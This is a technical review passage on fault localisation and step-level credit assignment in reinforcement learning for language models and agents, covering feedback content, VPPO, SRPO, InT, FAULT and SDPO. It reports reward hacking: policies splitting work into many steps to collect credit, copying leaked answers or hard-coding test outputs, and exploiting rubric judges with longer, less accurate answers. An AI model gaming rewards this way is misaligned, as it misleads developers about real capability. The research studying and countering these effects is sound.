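Rahman and colleagues tested Scout on 258 runs excluded from its training, 133 of them failures. They also tested it on the bioinformatics runs, a subject they had left out of training entirely. They report that Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger models, including in bioinformatics. With 133 failures, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so the test can detect large differences but not small ones.

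Scout also improved results when it chose among several finished attempts at each task. Success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 50.1% to 53.2% on BixBench, the bioinformatics benchmark. The Terminal-Bench gain amounts to seven or eight of the 89 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, Scout's choices beat those of Gemini 3 Flash by only 0.6 points, or three tasks out of 500.

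These gains are only indirect evidence for fault localisation, because Scout ranked the attempts by the estimated probability that the whole run was correct, regardless of which step it would have identified as faulty. The researchers suggest that such a verifier could provide step rewards for training agents, but they kept the agents' weights fixed in these tests.

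## What the feedback message should contain

Tan's policy received detailed diagnostics from Dafny and still almost never repaired a failed program. One possible reason is that a message can identify a fault without containing what a model needs to fix it. For the jacket rollout that ends at 181.8, a message could include any of these parts:

| Part | Example | What the policy must still work out |
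|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "Incorrect." | Where the error is and how to fix it |
| Location | "The first error is in step 3." | What is wrong with the step |
| Observed value | "Step 3 gives the tax as 0.6." | Why this is wrong |
| Rule broken | "10% of an amount is a tenth of it." | The tax and the later steps |
| Expected value | "The tax should be 6." | The later steps |
| Admissible alternatives | "From 60, you can calculate the tax, multiply by 1.1 or multiply by 3." | Which to choose, and the arithmetic |
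| Full solution | "60 + 6 = 66, and 3 × 66 = 198." | Nothing |

The parts of a feedback message differ in kind and in how much they reveal. The failing-test message "expected 198, got 181.8" reveals the final answer, while the rule about 10% identifies the error without revealing a number. An observed value adds little when the policy wrote it, but can be essential when it comes from running a program.

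### Which parts help with repair

Ray and Goyal (2026) tested some of these parts in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, using VeriHarness, a system in which a language model proposes an answer and external code checks it and returns feedback. (A later paper, *VeriHarness* (2026), uses the name for a different system.) The tasks were 50 short text games, each with three rooms, four objects and a two-step quest. The model wrote a plan of up to four commands. If the plan failed, the model received feedback and tried again, with at most four calls per game.

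In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the game rejected the second command. The basic feedback was the game's own error message, "Command 1 is not admissible in the current game state", which numbers commands from zero. The fullest version added the location, the rejected command and 12 commands the game would accept at that point. One of these was to take the spork from the chest, and the model won after using it in its next plan.

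| Feedback after a failure | Games won by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Games won by Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original error message | 14 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Location and observed value | 18 | 9 |
| Location, observed value and alternatives, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same three parts in JSON, with a failure label | 36 | 29 |

Most of the gain came from the list of alternatives. Between the first and last rows, the success rate rose by 44 percentage points for Qwen (95% interval 28 to 60) and 42 for Llama (28 to 56). JSON and prose did about equally well, although JSON needed slightly fewer calls. Extra calls did not help Qwen when it received the original error message. It won four games in a subset of 15 whether it had four, six or eight calls.

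The location and observed value had a small effect, but they mostly repeated what the model already had, since the original error gave the command's position and every retry included the rejected plan. A location could be much more useful in a long program whose error message doesn't include one.

Text games also suit this kind of feedback because the game can list valid commands. A compiler can sometimes list the types it would accept, but a proof checker can't list every useful next step. A verifier also can't describe a failure it doesn't detect. In a small check on 15 programming problems, Qwen's only wrong program passed the visible test, so there was no failure to report.

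This experiment tests repair by models with fixed weights, so it doesn't show what a policy would learn from the messages. If training allowed several attempts per episode, as Tan's did, better messages could produce some successes in groups where every episode would otherwise fail, giving GRPO something to compare. But the policy might learn to choose from the list without learning which commands are valid, in which case its first attempts wouldn't improve. Training could also teach it to use messages it can't use at first, so the ranking in the table might change.

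### Repair compared with a fresh attempt

Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, compared repairing a failed Lean proof with starting again. Ray and Goyal did not make this comparison because they showed the rejected plan in every retry. For each problem, Li and Li used a single failed proof, varied the contents of the next prompt, and sampled four new proofs.

Qwen3.6-27B solved 45 of 167 problems when the prompt contained only the problem and an instruction to write a correct proof. When the prompt also included a notice of failure and the model's own failed proof, it solved 18 and often copied the failed proof exactly. Adding the compiler's error message raised the number solved from 18 to 40. Adding a message of similar type and length from a different problem instead raised it only to 27, so the content of the correct message mattered. Most of the benefit came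 from 50 problems where the failed proof used outdated Lean 3 syntax. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a specialised model, solved 34 of 137 problems from scratch, 14 with its failed proof in the prompt, and 12 with both the failed proof and the error message.

An accurate message can therefore make up for the harm of showing the model a failed attempt and still leave repair no better than a fresh start. Repair also had no apparent advantage in longer runs of up to 64 attempts on 11 problems per model.

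Messages from a stronger model may help more than a model's own feedback. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models both as students solving problems and as teachers writing feedback. On olympiad-level maths, students solved an average of 43.9% of problems within ten attempts when they retried without messages, 48.6% with their own feedback and 60.5% with the best teacher for each student. The researchers picked that teacher by its results, which somewhat inflates the last figure. The retries without messages also kept earlier work in the prompt, so fresh attempts might have been a harder baseline to beat.

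### Training a verifier to write useful messages

In a refinement loop, a verifier repeatedly criticises a solution and a generator revises it. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, identify two reasons why such loops stall. An untrained verifier gives rising scores to solutions that are not improving, and its criticism is often too generic to act on. Its criticism can also be incoherent. In one example, the verifier rejected an answer of 54 and then argued that 54 was correct. Training the verifier on final-answer labels can improve its verdicts, but those labels don't identify the flaw in a solution.

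A model finds errors more easily when it can compare a solution with a correct one, and self-trained verification (STV) uses this to train a verifier. The verifier reads the generator's solution and writes a verdict and a message. Training then moves the verifier's output probabilities towards those of a copy of the model that can also see the reference solution. A separate reward encourages correct verdicts. After training, the verifier works without reference solutions.

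Training the verifier only to imitate messages written by the better-informed copy brought no gain. Wu and Raghunathan suggest that a verifier trained this way drifts into wording absent from its training data, a problem that STV reduces by training on the verifier's own outputs.

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Critics Help Catch Bugs in Mathematics*, also gave extra information to the model that wrote the messages, GPT-4. On its own, GPT-4 judged only 59.7% of steps correctly on a set of competition problems, so they gave it the correct step labels and asked for explanations. Training a verifier on 30,000 of these explanations, and then on the usual pass-or-fail labels, made it a slightly better reward model. A policy trained with this verifier scored 83.6% on GSM8K, compared with 81.8% for a policy trained with an ordinary one.

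Wu and Raghunathan tested STV with Qwen3-8B on maths problems that it solved sometimes, but less than 20% of the time. The final pass rate was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with the untrained one. To measure the effect of the messages alone, they supplied correct verdicts and changed only the text. Messages from the untrained verifier added 5.2 percentage points over a bare statement that the solution appeared to be incorrect, and STV messages added a further 3.2. The trained verifier's messages could still be muddled. For example, one criticised a figure of 140 hours and then derived the same figure.

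They then trained the generator inside the loop, starting from a model that had stopped improving under ordinary outcome-reward training. The verifier stayed fixed, and the reward depended only on whether the last revision was correct. The messages affected the weights only through the revisions they prompted. (Methods that train on the text of a message come later.)

The generator's first attempts also improved, although the reward was for the last one. Its pass rate without any feedback rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on a set that the original Qwen3-8B had never solved. Continuing ordinary training for the same number of steps brought no gain. The researchers also compared several kinds of help during training:

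| Further training | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| Loop with the generator's own feedback | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| Continuing from the first half of a reference solution | 29.1% | 38.5% |
| Loop with STV feedback | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The generator's own feedback produced 6.1 of the 7.5 points gained on first attempts, so most of that improvement didn't require a specially trained verifier. STV messages made more difference over repeated revision. The comparison didn't include a run with bare verdicts in the loop, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the messages and how much from practice at revising.

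Wu and Raghunathan also found that refinement beat choosing among fresh attempts for the original generator and the one trained in the loop, but not for the one trained only on outcome rewards. Their results may differ from Li and Li's partly because of the verifiers. Lean recognises any correct proof among fresh attempts, while a learned verifier may pick the wrong solution.

### Diagnosis and answer leakage

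A message that includes the answer can raise the success rate without teaching the policy anything useful. If all eight revised jacket rollouts copy 198 from the message, they all pass and GRPO gets no signal. If only some copy it, the update makes copying more likely. Similarly, a policy that writes programs can hard-code a test's expected output if the message includes it.

The third row of Wu and Raghunathan's table directly tests giving away part of the solution during training. Showing the policy half a solution improved first attempts by 5.4 points, perhaps because it let the policy practise later steps that it would rarely reach alone. STV feedback did slightly better, and the generator's own feedback did about as well without any reference solution. Because the verifier and generator were trained on the same problems, STV messages could have leaked remembered parts of solutions. The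 run with the generator's own feedback had no such source, so leakage is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

At test time, Cupiał and colleagues varied what the teacher knew while telling it not to reveal the answer. On language puzzles, giving teachers the answer raised students' success within ten attempts from 19.5% to 46.3%. On olympiad maths, it raised average accuracy over the ten attempts only from 42.8% to 47.5%, and giving teachers the full solution instead raised it to 47.1%. Knowing the answer helps most when the teacher couldn't otherwise work out what the student should have done.

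A model acting as judge found leaks in no more than 5% of the teachers' messages, and fewer when teachers didn't have the answer. But the longest episodes contain nine messages, so if each message independently had a 5% chance of a leak, 37% of those episodes would contain at least one. Leaks could therefore account for some of the gain on the puzzles.

Messages that reveal the answer can also distort comparisons between kinds of feedback. In *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (2026), two differences in how well learners revised their answers were no longer statistically significant after the researchers excluded such messages. *LeanTutor* (2026), which describes a tutor for mathematical proofs, therefore rates answer leakage separately from accuracy and relevance.

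### Rubrics and checklists

For essays or medical advice, there may be no single step to correct. Developers can instead split the feedback by criterion, using a rubric or checklist written for each prompt. The reward is usually a weighted total, like the jacket rollout's partial score of 0.5. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives a form that also allows penalties:

$$R = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

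Here s_i is 1 if the output meets criterion i and 0 otherwise, and w_i is the criterion's weight, which is negative if the criterion describes a flaw. Clipping keeps the result between 0 and 1.

Splitting a judgement into separate criteria gives a more detailed score and lets a program check some of them. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) used 130,000 instructions with checklists. A language model and, where possible, a program graded responses against the checklists, and the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to prefer the higher-ranked responses. Its scores on three benchmarks rose by 5.4%, 6.9% and 6.4% in relative terms, while other kinds of AI feedback had mixed results.

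The weighted sum lets easy criteria compensate for an essential one. If a jacket rubric had nine criteria about presentation and one about the total, all with equal weight, a neatly presented answer with the wrong total of 181.8 would score 0.9. One remedy is to group essential criteria so that an output earns credit only if it meets all of them.

The wording of a criterion also matters. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compares the judges used in training with a panel of three stronger models. Of 53,447 cases where a training judge gave credit that the whole panel rejected, 36% involved a criterion with several requirements, only some of which the output met. A criterion such as "Applies the discount and the tax correctly" invites this mistake, and splitting it into two would make the mistake less likely. With a weak judge on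 medical prompts, the share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training.

A better judge can't supply a criterion that the rubric lacks. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, 90.2% of the weight rewarded outputs for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. After a policy was trained on medical prompts with a strong judge, the panel preferred it to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric. When the panel judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts. The trained policy's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate.

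Rubrics written without a reference answer also train worse policies. Gupta and Joshi cite scores of 32.0 without references and 35.9 with them on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Negating the rubrics did far more damage in another study they cite, cutting the score from 23.4 to 2.9. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out random criteria at each training step, so that a fixed template earns rewards less reliably. This makes the criteria harder to exploit, but it can't penalise a false statement that no criterion covers.

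## Directing the training update at the located fault

In the jacket rollout that ends at 181.8, GRPO penalises the sound steps 1 and 2 as heavily as the wrong tax in step 3. Passing rollouts with the same opening can offset this penalty, but nothing offsets it when a sound opening appears only in a failing rollout. Suppose only one rollout combines the factors into a single multiplier, 0.75 × 1.1 × 3 = 2.475, and it makes its only mistake in the last line, when it multiplies 2.475 by 80. GRPO then makes the whole approach less probable.

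Failed attempts often begin with sound steps. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, sampled 3,000 failed maths rollouts from a training run and used a process reward model to find the first error in each. In 88% of them, at least one sound step came before the error, and the sound part averaged 34% of the steps. The researchers also restarted a partly trained model from such openings on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME. The model reached a correct answer at least once on eight problems that it had failed in all 32 full attempts. However, the restarts gave it many more chances, with up to 32 openings per problem and 32 continuations per opening.

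### Sparing the steps before the error

The method that Liu and colleagues propose, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), changes how much credit each token gets:

1. The policy writes eight rollouts with numbered steps, and an answer checker passes or fails each one.
2. A PRM scores the steps of each failed rollout. The first step that scores below 0.8 counts as the first error.
3. Every token of a passing rollout gets a credit of 1. In a failing rollout, tokens before the error get 0.5 and the rest get 0.
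4. The training program averages the credit over each rollout's tokens, then subtracts the group's mean from every token's credit. The result is the token's advantage, with no division by the standard deviation.

Suppose that the jacket rollouts all have five steps of equal length and that every failure has its first error in step 3. A failing rollout then has an average credit of 0.5 × 2/5, or 0.2, and the advantages depend on how many rollouts pass:

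| Passes out of 8 | Passing rollouts | Steps 1 and 2 of failures | Steps 3 to 5 of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| 2 | +0.6 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| 4 | +0.4 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| 6 | +0.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |

Unlike GRPO, VPPO gets a training signal from a group in which every rollout fails. But its protection of sound steps weakens as the policy improves, and by the time four of eight rollouts pass, the rule penalises those steps again. Liu and colleagues therefore raised any negative advantage on a sound opening to zero for their strongest starting model.

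On eight maths benchmarks, VPPO's average accuracy was 1.4 to 1.9 points above GRPO's for three Qwen3 models. The smaller base model scored 35.4% against 33.7%. The results don't include the spread across training runs, so gains of this size could partly be chance. Two comparison methods used step checks but gave every token in a rollout the same advantage. Mixing the PRM's average step score into the reward did worse than GRPO on all three models, and rewarding failures by their share of sound steps did worse on two. These comparisons suggest that it matters where in a rollout the credit is placed.

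Liu and colleagues also prove a much larger advantage in a simplified setting where each of H steps offers two options and only one sequence of choices is right. The number of samples needed grows roughly as 2^H/H with outcome rewards, but only roughly as H when training credits the correct steps before the first error. The proof assumes a verifier that always finds the first error.

The policy could exploit the credit for sound steps by splitting its work into many small steps, which placed more text before the first error. One solution used 26 steps for an algebra problem that took a differently trained policy four. The researchers reduced this splitting by withholding credit from the last part of the sound text, equal in length to the prompt. Average accuracy for the smaller base model rose from 34.4% to 35.4%, the figure given above. Raising the credit from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered accuracy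 to 33.0%, below GRPO, probably because a failed solution with a long sound opening then received nearly as much credit as a successful one.

### Restarting from just before the error

VPPO discourages the wrong step without looking for a better one. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, use the location to decide where to collect more rollouts. Their method, Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO), relies on the policy to find its own error:

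1. The policy attempts the prompt until one rollout fails.
2. It rereads the failed rollout and names the first wrong step.
3. The training program keeps the steps before that one and samples four continuations from there.
4. It also collects four ordinary rollouts from the prompt.
5. It calculates GRPO advantages separately within each set of four and leaves the kept steps out of the update.

In the jacket example, the four continuations start from the reduced price of 60. If one of them computes a tax of 6 and passes, its steps 3 to 5 get +1.73, while the same steps in the other three get −0.58. The four share everything up to the tax, so any difference between their results must come from what follows. A variant, Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO), restarts from a randomly chosen step of the failed rollout.

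The theory behind SRPO estimates what a good choice of restart point could save. A state, meaning the situation before a step, counts as improvable if some next step would raise the expected reward by at least τ over the policy's usual choice. Let p be the share of visited states that are improvable, and suppose that the other states offer almost no gain. Random restarts then find an average gain of about pτ, while restarts at improvable states find at least τ. The noise is about the same in both cases, and the number of samples needed to detect a gain grows with the inverse square of its size:

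$$n_{\text{random}} \propto \frac{1}{p^2\tau^2}, \qquad n_{\text{located}} \propto \frac{1}{\tau^2}$$

A policy that changes only at improvable states can also take a larger step in each iteration. With H steps and a maximum reward of R per step, the guaranteed improvement per iteration is τ²p²/(8HR) for random restarts and τ²p/(16HR) for restarts from located states. The ratio of the second to the first is 1/(2p). At p = 0.1, a perfect localiser needs one-hundredth as many samples, and the guaranteed improvement per iteration is five times as large. In the simplified jacket problem, only the state before step 3 is improvable, so p is 0.2 and a perfect localiser needs 1/25 as many samples.

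These figures compare guarantees for a single iteration, so the real saving could be smaller. The sample count excludes the checks that find improvable states, about ten per usable state at p = 0.1. The theory also assumes a localiser that never errs, but SRPO uses the policy's own judgement.

Samanta and colleagues trained two models on 400 olympiad problems and tested them on ten benchmarks in maths, science and general reasoning. With eight rollouts per prompt, SRPO had the best score on seven benchmarks for Qwen2.5-14B and on six for OLMo-3-7B. The researchers describe random restarts as comparable to GRPO, but on physics questions their effect differed between the two models. Qwen scored 26.9% after GRPO, 39.8% after random restarts and 45.5% after self-chosen restarts, while OLMo scored 42.3%, 33.9% and 54.5%. Most of Qwen's gain over GRPO on these questions came from restarting at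 all, while OLMo gained only when it chose the restart point. Scores for some methods varied by more than ten points across three seeds. On unseen problems from the olympiad collection used for training, none of the methods raised Qwen above its original 26.0%.

On medium-difficulty programming problems, SRPO reached a given pass rate two to three times faster than GRPO or random restarts. The researchers trained and tested on the same problems with different unit tests, so the result measures how fast the policy learned those problems, not how well it would do on new ones.

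They also compared the policy's restart points with the first error that Claude Opus 4.5 identified. About half of the restarts came at or before that error, and the rest came after it and so kept the error. At least one of the four continuations solved the problem in 28.7% of cases where the kept steps were error-free and 16.3% of cases where they were not. Some of this gap may reflect the difficulty of the problems rather than the choice of restart point, because a problem on which errors are hard to find may also be hard to solve.

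### Teaching a corrected step

Resampling helps only if the policy sometimes writes a better step by itself. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, tested this on 334 olympiad-level problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had failed in all of 128 attempts. They sampled 32 new continuations per problem from several starting points:

| Starting point | Success rate | Problems solved at least once |
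|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 0.098% | 40 |
| Just before the first error | 0.073% | 31 |
| Just after the first error | 0.071% | 29 |
| After a corrected step, written without a reference solution | 0.17% | 47 |
| After a corrected step, written with a reference solution | 1.56% | 80 |

Removing the error barely changed the success rate. At 0.073%, four continuations would include a pass only 0.3% of the time, so SRPO would get almost no signal from problems this hard. Replacing the error with a correct step raised the success rate about twentyfold.

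In Intervention Training (InT), the model that produced the failed rollout also writes the correction. It is given the problem, its rollout and a reference solution, which makes the error easier to find, as in self-trained verification. The model checks the rollout line by line and then writes one replacement step, such as "The tax is 10% of 60, which is 6." The training program discards replacements that contain the final answer. It also generates 32 continuations of each replacement and keeps the replacement only if at least one of them reaches the correct answer.

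Supervised fine-tuning on the kept examples raises the probability of the steps before the error and of the replacement. Ordinary outcome-reward training follows. The wrong step becomes less likely as the replacement becomes more likely, although it receives no direct penalty.

The choice of fine-tuning text made a large difference. The model solved 202 of 235 test problems after training on the sound steps and the replacement. It solved 162 when Yang and colleagues left out the sound steps, perhaps because it then started its solutions differently and never reached the point where the replacement applied. Adding the rest of a successful solution cut the number to 111. The researchers suggest that copying whole solutions makes the model's later attempts less varied.

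Locating the error matters more when it comes late. Yang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to find the first error in failed rollouts and report that over 60% of these errors came after step 50, where a step is a short stretch of text between line breaks. (Elsewhere in the paper they give the figure as over 70%.) Penalising every step equally would penalise at least 50 sound steps in each of these rollouts. A hint taken from the start of a reference solution would also do little about an error that late.

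Only about a quarter of the hard problems yielded a usable correction. The final model scored 25.6% on 40 problems from IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad questions, compared with 11.7% for the original model. Most of that 14-point gain came from ordinary reinforcement learning, which reached 23.5% without corrections. Across all four test benchmarks, the average was 34.9% with InT and 32.0% with ordinary reinforcement learning. The paper's own averages show a wider gap because they include reward on the training problems. Fine-tuning on the reference solutions before reinforcement learning gave an average of 21.2%, below the original model's 25.1%, so using the solutions to produce corrections worked much better.

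### Pricing an agent's own errors

A long agent run may contain several errors of unequal importance, and there may be no reference solution to compare it with. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *My FAULT*, turn an agent's diagnosis of its own run into penalties for particular steps. To prepare the agent, GPT-5.6 Sol writes reports on its runs. Each report lists the errors by type and step, with an exact quotation from the step. The agent learns to write reports of this kind, and reinforcement learning then proceeds without GPT-5.6 Sol:

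1. The agent finishes a run and reports its errors, knowing whether the run succeeded.
2. A program discards any reported error whose quotation doesn't appear in the cited step.
3. The program sets a price for each type of error by comparing successful and failed runs at the same task. Types that go with failure cost more, up to a price of 1, and types that don't cost nothing.
4. It works out a total penalty for the run and divides it among the cited steps.

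If type k has price w_k and occurs n_k times in a run of T steps, the total penalty P and the share δ_t for step t are

$$P = \lambda \min\left(1, \sum_k w_k\frac{n_k}{T}\right), \qquad \delta_t = P\,\frac{h_t}{\sum_s h_s}$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalties and h_t is the summed price of the errors at step t. Suppose an agent takes the wrong object at one step of a 20-step run (price 1) and searches the same cupboard twice at another (price 0.5). With λ = 1, the total is 1.5/20, or 0.075, of which 0.05 goes to the first step and 0.025 to the second. The program subtracts these amounts from the run's reward at the two steps, then compares every step with the group average. A cap keeps the penalties from pushing a successful run below a failed one.

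The comparison also includes a second term from GiGPO, an earlier method that compares steps taken from similar situations in different runs.

The quotation check confirms only that the agent or tool produced the quoted text, not that the text was a mistake. The penalty for each error type reflects its association with failed runs, so an error type can carry a large penalty because it is common in runs that fail for another reason. The training program doesn't reward or penalise the text of the diagnoses, which removes the most direct incentive for the agent to report fewer errors.

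To test whether the penalties fell on the right steps, Zhu and colleagues had a separate model, Qwen3.8-Max, read 300 failed training runs and mark the decisive step in each, meaning the earliest one whose correction would most likely have turned the failure into a success. They then ranked the steps of each run by penalty. A run scored 1 if the marked step had the largest penalty, 1/2 if it had the second largest, and so on, with one step of error allowed. The average score was 0.494 for FAULT, 0.303 for GiGPO and 0.266 for a random ranking. FAULT's largest penalty fell exactly on the marked step in 82 of the 300 runs. GiGPO's did so in only 21, and it usually fell several steps too late.

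This is good evidence that FAULT assigns blame better than GiGPO, but 82 of 300 is only 27%. The marked steps are uncertain, since even the best large models that Rahman and colleagues tested usually missed the exact first mistake in long runs. The agent and Qwen3.8-Max might also agree because language models tend to notice the same kinds of mistake. Correcting the marked step and rerunning the agent from there would be a more direct test.

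FAULT also gets a signal from groups where every run has the same result. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, 95% of groups gave it a usable signal, compared with 72% for GiGPO and 41% for GRPO. Trained with FAULT, the 4-billion-parameter agent completed 91.0% of 134 unseen tasks, compared with 80.6% for GiGPO and 71.6% for GRPO from the same starting checkpoint. On question-answering tasks of at most four steps, FAULT scored 43.8%, below the two alternatives' 46.5% and 45.7%. These results fit the idea that locating the fault matters more in long runs, where more steps could be at fault.

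It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from directing the diagnostic penalty at the located fault. An earlier design that spread the penalty over every step completed 77.6% of the household tasks, but it also used a different penalty scale, and at one point the program failed to update its penalties.

### When the located step is wrong

None of these methods locates errors reliably. On 1,700 wrong-answer solutions from ProcessBench, the PRM in VPPO named the exact first error in 63.2%, an earlier step in 25.0% and a later one in 7.3%, and found no error in 4.5%. About half of SRPO's restarts came too late. FAULT's diagnoser began reinforcement learning with the main error within two steps of GPT-5.6 Sol's location only 48% of the time, below the 60% that the researchers had set as a minimum. The consequences depend on the method and on the direction of the mistake:

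| Method | Location too early | Location too late |
|---|---|---|
| VPPO | Penalises some sound steps | Gives credit to the wrong step |
| SRPO | Samples some sound steps again | Starts every continuation with the error in place |
| InT | Replaces a sound step | Can teach the policy the error |
| FAULT | Penalises a sound step | Penalises a consequence and spares the cause |

Liu and colleagues call it benign when the PRM places the first error too early, because VPPO still gives credit only to sound steps. That is largely right when some rollouts pass, since GRPO would have penalised the steps after the false alarm anyway. When every rollout fails, GRPO would not have penalised those steps, but VPPO can. If the PRM finds no error, VPPO gives the whole rollout no credit, as GRPO would. Placing the first error too late is worse because VPPO can then reward the actual error. If two of eight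 jacket rollouts pass and the PRM places one failure's first error at step 4, the false tax of 0.6 in that rollout gets an advantage of about +0.09 instead of −0.4.

SRPO is the least exposed to this kind of mistake. It leaves the kept steps out of the update, so an error among them gets no credit, and the continuations' rewards still depend on the answer checker. The main drawback is wasted sampling, because continuations that start from an error rarely pass. Those that do pass can teach the policy to detect and correct its mistakes.

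InT is more exposed to errors in locating the fault because fine-tuning makes all the kept steps more probable. If the model overlooks an error in step 3 and corrects step 5 instead, fine-tuning also makes the false step 3 more probable. Trying 32 continuations doesn't reliably prevent this because, as with hard Monte Carlo labels, the example passes the filter if even one continuation happens to recover from the error.

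FAULT can slightly reinforce an error that the diagnosis misses. If all runs in a group fail, they have the same reward, and the penalties on the cited steps pull the group average below that reward. Every uncited step is then slightly above average. If all eight runs in the earlier example had a penalty of 0.075 over 20 steps, each uncited step would get an advantage of about +0.004. This is a small effect, but it makes an overlooked mistake more probable, whereas GRPO would have left its probability unchanged.

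A developer can reduce late locations by making the verifier stricter. When Liu and colleagues raised the PRM's threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, late locations fell from 14.6% to 7.3% and early ones rose from 11.2% to 25.0%. This tradeoff is worthwhile for short solutions but not for the long rollouts in InT, where most first errors come after step 50. With so many sound steps to check, even a low false-alarm rate makes a false alarm likely well before the real error, and VPPO would then give no credit to most of the sound steps it is meant to protect.

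## Learning from written feedback

A message such as "Step 3: 10% of 60 is 6, not 0.6" can't go into the GRPO formula because it isn't a number. FAULT turns its reports into penalties on particular steps, while the training loops of Tan and of Wu and Raghunathan use messages only to prompt another attempt. A message can also affect the weights more directly. Adding the message to a language model's context changes the probabilities it gives to the next token, and the size of that change at each token can serve as a training signal.

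### From a message to token advantages

Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter and colleagues introduced in January 2026, works this way. In distillation, a student model learns to match the token probabilities of a teacher, usually a stronger model. In SDPO the policy is both student and teacher, and the teacher differs mainly in having extra information in its prompt:

1. The policy samples several rollouts for a prompt, without any feedback.
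2. The verifier checks each rollout and returns its messages.
3. For each failed rollout, the training program writes a second prompt for the teacher. It contains the problem and a passing rollout from the same group, or the verifier's message if none passed.
4. The program runs the teacher over the existing rollout and records the probabilities it gives to the possible tokens at each position. The teacher writes nothing new, so this takes much less time than sampling another rollout.
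5. The optimiser moves the policy's probabilities under the original prompt towards the teacher's.

The loss adds up the gap between the two distributions at every position:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, f is the feedback and y_{<t} is the part of the rollout before position t. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical. The optimiser treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed, since otherwise it could also reduce the loss by teaching the teacher to ignore the feedback. The gradient has the same form as in GRPO, but every candidate token v at every position has its own advantage:

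$$A_t(v) = \log\frac{\pi(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Suppose the policy has reached the tax in step 3 of the jacket problem, and each number is a single token. Without feedback, it writes "0.6" with probability 0.60. With the message in its prompt, the probability falls to 0.06, so the token's advantage is log(0.06/0.60), or about −2.3.

| Next token | Probability without feedback | Probability with feedback | Advantage | Push on its score |
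|---|---|---|---|---|
| "0.6" | 0.60 | 0.06 | −2.30 | −0.63 |
| "6" | 0.25 | 0.90 | +1.28 | +0.64 |
| Anything else | 0.15 | 0.04 | −1.32 | −0.01 |

The last column shows how strongly the update raises or lowers the token's score, the number that the network converts into a probability. It is the token's probability without feedback, multiplied by the difference between its advantage and the average advantage (−1.26 here). Nearly all of the update's effect is to move probability from "0.6" to "6", although this rollout never contained "6". Where the message barely changes the probabilities, the advantage is close to zero. For example, if the probability of "20" in step 1 rises from 0.95 to 0.96, its advantage is +0.01, whereas GRPO would give that token the same −0.58 as the mistake. The probabilities implicitly locate the mistake, so the policy doesn't have to be prompted to identify the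 wrong step.

SDPO can therefore learn from a group in which every rollout fails, provided that the verifier returns a message. But its loss contains no reward, so the verdict affects training only through the teacher's input. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the advantages, since matching the teacher isn't the same as passing more often.

### The original results

With Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench v6, SDPO reached 48.8%, against 41.2% for a strengthened version of GRPO, and it matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the generations. The feedback consisted of error reports and failing tests. However, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, point out that both methods trained and tested on the same 131 questions. Training used only half of the unit tests, which limits the benefit of hard-coding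 their answers, but the result still measures how well the policy learned those questions, not how well it would do on new ones.

Two ablations help to show where the gain came from. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged the token advantages over each rollout, so that every token got the same number as in GRPO, SDPO still beat GRPO, though by less. The feedback was therefore useful even without locating the fault, and locating it added more. They also varied what the teacher read, and measured accuracy by step 60:

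| In the teacher's prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Verifier's message | 39.9% |
| Passing rollout | 42.6% |
| Both sources | 48.3% |
| Both sources and the original attempt | 44.5% |

Messages alone did no better than GRPO's final 41.2%, so the headline gain depends on having passing rollouts as well. (Adding the original attempt to the prompt made the teacher more likely to repeat it.)

A separate experiment tested feedback messages on questions where almost no attempts passed. Hübotter and colleagues ran SDPO on one hard programming question at a time, updating the weights after each batch of attempts. On nine questions that the original model solved in under 3% of sets of 64 attempts, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling and 35.6% for a conversation that kept the feedback in the prompt. For most of these questions, the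 teacher couldn't write a correct solution at the start even with the feedback, yet its token probabilities still helped. The paper reports that SDPO needed about a third as many attempts to reach a 22% chance of success. The average number of attempts fell by a factor of only about 1.2, and on four of the nine questions SDPO needed more attempts than repeated sampling.

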